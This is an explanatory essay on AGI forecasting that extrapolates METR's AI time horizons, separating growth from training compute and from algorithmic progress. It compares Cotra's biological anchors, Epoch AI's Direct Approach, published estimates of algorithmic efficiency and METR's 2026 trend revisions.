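# Algorithmic Progress in Forecasts That Extrapolate AI Time Horizons

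## Time horizons, algorithmic progress and why one trend cannot separate them

To forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a skilled person can, forecasters need some quantity to extrapolate. Since 2025 several have used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the measurement. On its chart, time horizons plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates fall close to a straight line, and the time horizon of the most capable models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Extending the line far enough gives time horizons of weeks or months.

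The trend in time horizons is the combined result of at least two things. Developers used far more computing power for training, and they found better ways to use it. Either could slow down without the other. David Rein, who worked on the METR measurements, raised this worry in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that money and compute have also been growing, perhaps exponentially, and that inputs like these "might not be durable". Rein had initially been very sceptical that a chart with time on the horizontal axis would show any robust trend.

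### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored their attempts.

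Agents mostly succeed at short tasks and mostly fail at long ones, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each AI's results:

success probability = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

In this formula, *t* is the task's length, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

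For a hypothetical AI with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are *h* divided by *t*. The odds are even on a two-hour task, 2 to 1 (a 67% chance of success) on a one-hour task, and 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task. The AI's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes. It would still complete an eight-hour task one time in five.

METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the general formula for the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A flatter curve widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. With β = 0.5, the same AI would still have a two-hour horizon at 50%, but its 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β values of about 0.8 to 1.

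A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the AI works alone, and the AI's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a contractor, who needs longer than an experienced insider. The figure also applies to only one kind of work. In a separate note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower.

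Individual measurements are also rough. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. When METR tested alternative curves, it found that reasonable choices lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

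For a long extrapolation, though, an error in the trend's slope matters more than an error in its level. If every time horizon is really half as long as METR estimates, each forecast date moves later by one doubling time, about seven months. If the slope is really half as steep, the wait until each forecast date doubles. A forecaster therefore mostly needs to know what determines the slope.

### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

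Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Methods here include the design of the network, the training procedure and the choice of data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) illustrates this with a case in which each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, so effective compute doubles every 12 months even if training compute stays the same.

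The rate of algorithmic progress depends on which performance one holds fixed. According to the computer vision paper, a low performance threshold tends to understate progress. With language models, the measure of performance also matters, because training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it learns to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on the second stage. A rate of progress estimated from loss therefore misses better reinforcement learning methods, which could matter a great deal for finishing long tasks.

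### The growth identity

Write *Y* for the 50% time horizon, *C* for training compute and *A* for the efficiency multiplier that algorithms supply. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so that *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*) for some smooth function *F*. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time then gives

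d log *Y*/d*t* = ε × (d log *C*/d*t* + d log *A*/d*t*)

The growth rate of the time horizon equals the elasticity ε times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The elasticity is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add when measured in doublings per year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice, and if efficiency grows threefold, it doubles 1.58 times. Effective compute then doubles 3.58 times a year, which is twelvefold growth. A time horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 1.71 times a year, so its elasticity with respect to effective compute is 1.71 / 3.58, or about 0.48. At that value, doubling the time horizon takes slightly more than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

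The equation follows by calculus from *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*), so the only substantive assumption is that the two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that ten times the compute must lengthen the horizon as much as ten times the efficiency. This assumption has some support. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but they also write that algorithmic improvements "can substitute for compute limitations". However, they suggest that training models to act as agents may be a more compute-efficient way to lengthen horizons than pretraining is. If so, an improvement to agent training and an improvement to pretraining could save the same amount of compute on some other test but lengthen the horizon by different amounts.

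The equation also has no term for the compute a model uses while it works on a task. That compute has grown since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering, and any resulting increase in the time horizon is included in the algorithmic term or the elasticity.

The elasticity, ε, also does not have to stay constant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. If equal multiples of time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, they probably do not all require the same multiple of effective compute.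 A forecaster can make the curve bend by letting ε change, even if both inputs keep growing as before.

### Two histories behind one line

Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year. That could be fourfold growth in training compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, or it could be twofold and sixfold. With the same elasticity of 0.48, both histories produce the same seven-month doubling time, and no chart of horizon against date can tell them apart. They differ in their software share, the fraction of growth in effective compute (counted in doublings) that comes from algorithmic progress. They also differ in what happens next if an input slows:

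| | 4× compute, 3× algorithms | 2× compute, 6× algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Software share | 44% | 72% |
| Doubling time if both inputs keep growing | 7 months | 7 months |
| If algorithmic progress makes half as many doublings a year | 9.0 months | 10.9 months |
| If algorithmic progress stops | 12.5 months | 25.1 months |
| If training compute stops growing | 15.8 months | 9.7 months |

Going from a two-hour horizon to a 128-hour one takes six doublings, or three and a half years if the trend continues. If algorithmic progress stopped today, the same increase would take a little over six years under the first history and twelve and a half years under the second.

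Better data on compute would help, but it would not settle how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose training compute is known to grow fourfold a year. A seven-month doubling time fits both threefold algorithmic progress a year with an elasticity of 0.48 and sixfold progress with an elasticity of 0.37. If algorithmic progress then stopped, the doubling time would be 12.5 months in the first case and 16 months in the second.

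Both rates are well within the range of published estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that algorithmic progress in pretraining doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). The interval is wide partly because training compute and algorithmic innovation have risen together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this high correlation as a common obstacle. The newest methods mostly appear in the largest models, so it is hard to credit a gain to one or the other. Separating them requires models that break the pattern, such as small models with new methods or large ones with old methods.

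Even in 2026, published accounts disagree widely about how much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared the best-performing model in its data from 2022–23 with the best from 2024–25, and found that the share of benchmark performance explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%. In its counterfactual analysis, scaling alone could account for the entire improvement at the frontier. In December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. These claims cover different periods and models, so both may be right. But Kaplan can see training runs that outsiders have to estimate, and he adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. An outside analysis that relied on such overestimates for the newest models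 would attribute to compute some gains that came from algorithmic progress.

The table assumes that one input can stop while the other continues as before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute at larger scales, so some of what looks like steady invention may come from developers applying the same ideas with ever more compute. In the extreme case, where all of the threefold annual gain in the table's first column depends on scale, a halt in compute growth would stop the time horizon from growing at all, rather than stretch its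 doubling time to 15.8 months.

### What "implicit" can mean

People often say that algorithmic progress is "implicit" in a time horizon forecast. The word can mean three different things, and which one applies depends on the forecast.

Some forecasts have no parameter for algorithms. Kwa and colleagues regress the logarithm of time horizon on release date, so the slope combines the effects of compute and algorithms. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential is a pattern in the measurements rather than something the method builds in. Anyone who expects software progress to slow has to decide separately how much to reduce the slope.

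Other forecasts include a parameter for software progress but use it only for later speedups, once AI systems start to accelerate research. Until then, the curve is a function of time alone. The parameter is a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up progress, and its effect depends on whether it applies to software progress or to all AI progress. If AI assistance doubles the pace of software progress alone, the seven-month doubling time falls to 4.9 months with a software share of 44% and to 4.1 months with a share of 72%, so the forecaster still needs to know the share. Lowering the multiplier only weakens the later acceleration, so it cannot show what would happen if ordinary, human-led software progress faltered next year.

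Finally, a model may derive the rate of algorithmic progress from another input. Whitfill and colleagues derive it from the growth of experimental compute, the computing power a developer uses for research experiments. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when that growth slows, and users of the model can't change its rate separately. To represent a shortage of good ideas while compute keeps growing, they would have to change the assumed link between experiments and progress.

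## Compute-based forecasts that state a rate of algorithmic progress

Before METR measured any time horizons, the best-known forecasts of AGI extrapolated computing power. They state a separate rate of algorithmic progress, so a critic can dispute that rate or see how changing it affects the forecast date. Such a forecast starts from an estimate of the effective compute needed to train an AGI. It then projects three things separately: how much a developer will spend on its largest training run, how many operations a dollar buys, and how much compute better algorithms save. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute available in each year, and AGI becomes feasible when that exceeds the requirement.

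If everything grows steadily, the wait is a single division:

years until AGI = log₁₀(*T* / *E*) / (*c* + *a*)

*T* is the required effective compute and *E* is the effective compute of the largest training run so far. Training compute grows at rate *c* and algorithmic efficiency at rate *a*, both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) is the landmark forecast of this kind. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra estimates the compute required by taking a weighted average of several biological "anchors". Some start from the computing power of the human brain, and another uses the total computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. The brain-based anchors also depend on how far ahead an AI must learn to plan,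 from seconds to years. This planning horizon affects how much compute training requires, and it differs from METR's time horizon.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, about image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The 2019 model needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed much slower progress, about 30% a year according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective. She reasoned that many researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards training a transformative model, which might also need advances on several sub-problems at once. She wrote, "I have done very little research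 into algorithmic progress trends." The 30% covers only incremental improvement, and she considered separately the chance of a breakthrough that makes an impossible training run feasible.

Cotra's median date for AGI was 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson's takeoff model made the rate of algorithmic progress depend on research effort, including effort by AIs, and the median moved to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions of both models against measured growth. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because training compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold.

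The formula roughly estimates how much of the error came from algorithms. Cotra's report placed AGI about twelve orders of magnitude of compute beyond GPT-3.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (expected) | 1.3× (expected) | 22 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 1.3× (expected) | 18 |
| 2.8× (expected) | 3.0× (measured) | 13 |
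| 3.6× (measured) | 3.0× (measured) | 12 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone shortens the wait for AGI by more than eight years, compared with less than four for correcting compute growth alone. Assuming steady growth is a simplification (the first row would put AGI in about 2042, not 2053), but the full models seem to behave similarly. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured inputs, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

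Some critics had identified this weakness years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that progress would be faster, though he had two more years of data than Cotra. Hobbhahn also objected that she had entered algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a distribution, which made the whole forecast overconfident. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the current median forecast date. Because she had stated the rate, other people could find and correct the mistake, but this didn't help anyone who relied on the forecast in 2020.

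### The Direct Approach

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI published an interactive forecast built on its Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws instead of biology. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from the model's size and the amount of training data. As the loss falls, a judge has to read more text to tell the model's writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI estimates how much compute a model would need to pass as an expert over a text about as long as a scientific paper.

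That estimate depends heavily on two guesses from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The first is that a human judge must need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (word fragments) to tell a transformative model's text from a person's. The second is that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge would. The middle values of both guesses imply that a transformative model has to fool the ideal judge for about 400 tokens. Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound and scales the requirement down, because there may be routes to transformative AI that take less compute than imitating human text. For example, an estimate of 10^32 operations becomes 10^30.

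The algorithmic rate again comes from computer vision. Epoch AI's main text gives 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a 2.5-fold gain, with an 80% interval of 1.8-fold to sixfold. The model multiplies the rate in orders of magnitude by another polled guess, with a median of 0.66, about how progress towards transformative AI compares with progress in vision. The technical appendix instead gives the baseline as 0.55 orders of magnitude, apparently left over from an earlier staff poll with the same interval. After the adjustment, the central rate is about 1.8-fold a year on the main text's baseline and 2.3-fold on the appendix's.

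Epoch AI also limits the total gain, because exponential improvement is unlikely to continue indefinitely. In each simulation the efficiency multiplier is

*A* = *L* × (1 − exp(−*G* / *L*))

where *G* is the gain that steady growth since 2022 would have produced and *L* is the limit. While *G* is below a tenth of *L*, the limit makes almost no difference, and once *G* is well past *L*, progress stops. The median limit is 5.2 orders of magnitude, or about 160,000-fold, and the middle 80% of simulations have limits between 2.2 and 12 orders. At 2.3-fold a year, steady growth would reach the median limit in 2036, but it would reach a limit of 2.2 orders in 2028.

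The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, so the limit on how far algorithms can improve has little effect on it. The limit has more effect on the late dates. A tenth of the simulations have no transformative AI before 2084, and in some of them algorithms have reached their limit and spending has reached the maximum share of world output that the model allows.

Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls in March 2024, but the formula still shows roughly how the date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.3-fold, reaching the requirement in 2029, six years after the starting point, means covering 5.5 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress added half as many orders of magnitude a year, the date would move to mid-2030, and with no algorithmic progress it would move to about 2033. The same halving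 adds three and a half years in the last row of the table above. The proportional delays are similar (25% and 30%) because they depend on the software share, but the delay in years also depends on how far away AGI was to begin with.

### Direct estimates of the rate

Both forecasts borrowed their rates from image classifiers. Researchers have since estimated the rate for language models, and the answers differ a good deal.

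*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It adds two terms to a standard scaling law, so that each parameter and each piece of training data becomes more effective at a constant exponential rate. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so if both became twice as effective every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, the paper's central estimate. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted held-out models well. Versions in which better algorithms also change how steeply performance improves with scale did almost as well, so the data do not firmly support a fixed rate that applies at every scale. The paper covers only pretraining, and it found that growth in compute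 contributed more than algorithms did over the period.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures performance differently, combining many benchmarks into one capability scale so that models that never took the same tests can be compared. The researchers then matched capability to training compute and estimated how much of the improvement came from additional compute and how much from better algorithms. They found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year, a rate only just inside the older paper's interval. Because benchmarks test finished models, this estimate can include gains from reinforcement learning, which the older paper excludes.

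*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a still higher figure. It finds that the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. This rate measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities. Developers who are catching up can train small models on the output of larger ones, whose compute is not counted in the small model's total. A forecast of AGI needs the rate for capabilities that no model has reached yet, and catch-up progress could be a poor guide to that rate.

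The assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the forecast. With five orders of magnitude more effective compute needed and training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, AGI is 6.2 years away if algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year, 5.1 years at 2.7-fold, 3.7 years at sixfold and just over two years at 60-fold.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities came with some evidence about compute. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that many used far fewer. The forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that these training totals include reinforcement learning.

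When Epoch AI built its forecast in 2023, the largest training run had already used on the order of 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 in three years would take growth of about 2.2-fold a year, well below the 3.6-fold in Crox's comparison. If capabilities kept improving at least as fast as before with so little extra compute, algorithms must have made up the difference. But "most" allows exceptions, and a reply to backslashN notes that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 operations.

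自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of how much each algorithm contributed, so Kaplan's claim gives no rate of algorithmic progress. Read literally, "dominated" means only that software accounted for more than half of the improvement. That need not mean algorithms improved faster than the older estimate of 2.7-fold a year, which would give a software share of 56% if training compute grew only 2.2-fold a year. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer that lost access to chips might therefore improve its algorithms more slowly, even if its final training runs were small.

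The figures Kaplan published also show how much an estimate based on pretraining loss can miss. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

The pace has not been constant either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. More compute, better algorithms or training data closer to the test sample could all contribute to the faster fall. The seven-fold figure is therefore not a new rate of algorithmic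 progress, but it is a reason to distrust any forecast that projects the average rate of 2012–2023 through the next decade.

### Gains that grow with scale

Compute-based forecasts assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* describes this as a sideways shift in the curve that relates compute to capability. For innovations such as the transformer, though, the reduction grows with scale.

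*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how the efficiency advantage of transformers over LSTMs changes with compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a transformer was six times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10^15 training operations and 28 times as efficient at about 10^17, so the advantage slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to the scale at which the transformer first appeared in 2017 gives a 91-fold advantage, most of which came from using more compute, without further invention.

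Forecasts that project compute and algorithms separately leave this out, so if spending on training stops growing, the date moves back further than the formula implies.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on how they handle scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. Suppose the company instead trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is only 2.5-fold.

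Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, which would keep the bias small. The bias could be larger in published estimates. The data in *Algorithmic progress in language models* span eleven years, during which the compute of the largest runs grew enormously, so early innovations had plenty of time to gain from scale.

### A stated rate and an uncertain requirement

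Stating the rate of algorithmic progress, *a*, makes it easier to estimate the effect of a software slowdown. The user can lower *a* and recalculate without guessing how much of a combined trend comes from algorithms. However, the forecast also depends on *T*, the effective compute that AGI requires, which nobody has measured.

In the Direct Approach, the compute requirement is extremely sensitive to guesses by Epoch AI's staff. Under Epoch AI's scaling law, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks with roughly the 0.15 power of compute. Making an ideal judge read ten times as much text therefore takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, or 4.6 after the model scales the requirement down. If people were ten times better judges than the staff supposed, the crossing date would come about five years later, whereas halving the rate of algorithmic progress delayed it by only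 one and a half years. Epoch AI calls the guess about human judges perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

Cotra's average is less sensitive to her choice of anchors than it looks, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, perhaps by luck. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

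Extrapolating time horizons doesn't require an estimate of *T*, but the forecaster has to decide what time horizon counts as AGI. If time horizons double every seven months, making the required horizon ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings to the forecast, or just under two years. That is less than the five-year swing in the Direct Approach. However, an AI that completes month-long benchmark tasks might still fail at a month of ordinary work. The two approaches can be combined. Whitfill and colleagues infer the growth of effective compute from time horizon data, and the AI Futures Model plots time horizon against effective compute.

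Another advantage of a time horizon requirement is that evidence can count against it before AGI arrives. AIs can already do most of the tasks that take people a few seconds, so Astral Codex Ten rules out Cotra's shortest planning horizon. A compute requirement is harder to test early. Each larger training run that fails to produce AGI rules out some low values, and Epoch AI adjusts its distribution for this, but high values can't be ruled out until someone trains a model with that much compute.

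## METR's trend line and its extrapolation to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extrapolate to a time horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose a month for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo has argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would surpass people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might learn the background to a job as a new hire does. The forecast covers only software tasks, so its milestone is much narrower than AGI.

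### The measurements behind the line

The paper uses 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which take 1 to 30 seconds, so that they could also measure models from before 2023.

The human times come from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the two collections of longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves. METR concedes that counting only successful attempts biases task lengths downward, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out.

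METR fitted the trend to 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The doubling time is 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because most of the error in the horizon estimates is shared across models. If the suite's two-hour tasks are easy for AIs, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will barely change.

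Horizons at 80% success doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. METR notes that the two estimates are not fully independent, because it reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation of the trend than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved about as fast on them as on the cleaner ones. However, the average score is only 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so similar trends within that range are weak evidence about ordinary office work.

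### Release date as the only input

The trend line is an ordinary regression with one explanatory variable:

log(time horizon) = *k* + *g* × release date

Here *k* sets the level of the line and *g* sets its slope. The regression does not include training compute, chip prices, research budgets or the number of researchers. In the growth identity, *g* equals the elasticity multiplied by the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Spending more on chips and adding staff who find better methods both raise *g*, but the regression has no separate coefficient for either.

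Extending the line therefore assumes that the product of the elasticity and the combined growth stays at its 2019–2025 average, which is a weaker assumption than steady algorithmic progress.

### From two hours to 167

Going from o3's 110-minute horizon to one month of work (167 hours) takes about 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling from April 2025, the horizon would reach one month at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is a little later, mid-2029, because o3 lies above the fitted line.

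To get a range of dates, Kwa and colleagues randomly perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, added noise to the human times and varied the settings of the curve fit. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion section gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, which matches the width of about two years stated elsewhere in the paper.

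The two-year interval is remarkably narrow for a forecast of this kind because it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from these two sources. The published range therefore does not cover a slowdown in software progress, which would be a change in the trend.

A speedup was already visible in the original data. o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to only the 2024–2025 models predicted a one-month horizon earlier, in 2027 or possibly late 2026. The researchers had little confidence in that fit, which used only seven models.

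### What could change the slope

Kwa and colleagues discuss the possible changes in an appendix but do not quantify any of them. Each one fits naturally into the growth identity.

METR expects agency training, meaning training models to act as agents, to steepen the trend if anything. This training counts as algorithmic progress in the broad sense, since it is a better method. But if it lengthens horizons more than it improves other abilities, part of its effect would show up as a higher elasticity.

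Limits on compute could flatten the trend, and the forecast depends heavily on how much of the loss better algorithms make up. In the earlier example, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, a partial offset could put efficiency growth between threefold and sixfold. The doubling time would then be between 9.7 months, with threefold growth, and seven months, with sixfold growth.

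Automated AI research would speed up algorithmic progress, and better AIs could then speed it up further. Kwa and colleagues could only mention this possibility in 2025, because there was not yet evidence like that in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

They also remark that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than exponentially, even if compute and algorithms kept improving at the same rate as before. In the identity, the elasticity would grow without limit.

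Cotra (2026) suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that if longer projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, AIs that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project divides quite well. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, the last few doublings of the time horizon need less algorithmic progress than the earlier ones did.

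### Revisions to the trend in 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The new suite changed the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
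|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is less reassuring than it appears, because METR reused the earlier estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth without any comparable change in the AIs. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR says that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

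The estimated doubling time also depends on the dates chosen. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, against roughly 210 historically. By the end of that year, the estimate from METR's original suite was 109 days for the period since 2024. Recent progress has clearly been faster than the seven-month trend, but each window contains so few models that one strong release can move the estimate by weeks. *METR Time Horizons* gives a temporary boost from reinforcement learning as one explanation for the faster pace.

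When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra reports its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than two years of progress on the seven-month trend. Opus 4.5, released about two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. By March, she guessed it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

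Saturation also makes the analyst's choices matter more. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, which affected the trend line's slope as well as its level. The correction lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At the original growth rate, o3's horizon would have reached only about 13 hours by then.

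The 2025 paper's headline doubling time was seven months. Some press accounts of the update say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that was the post-2023 rate. The distinction matters when checking for acceleration. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days in the last two rows of the table, so the November figure supports the faster trend but gives no clear sign that the trend is still speeding up.

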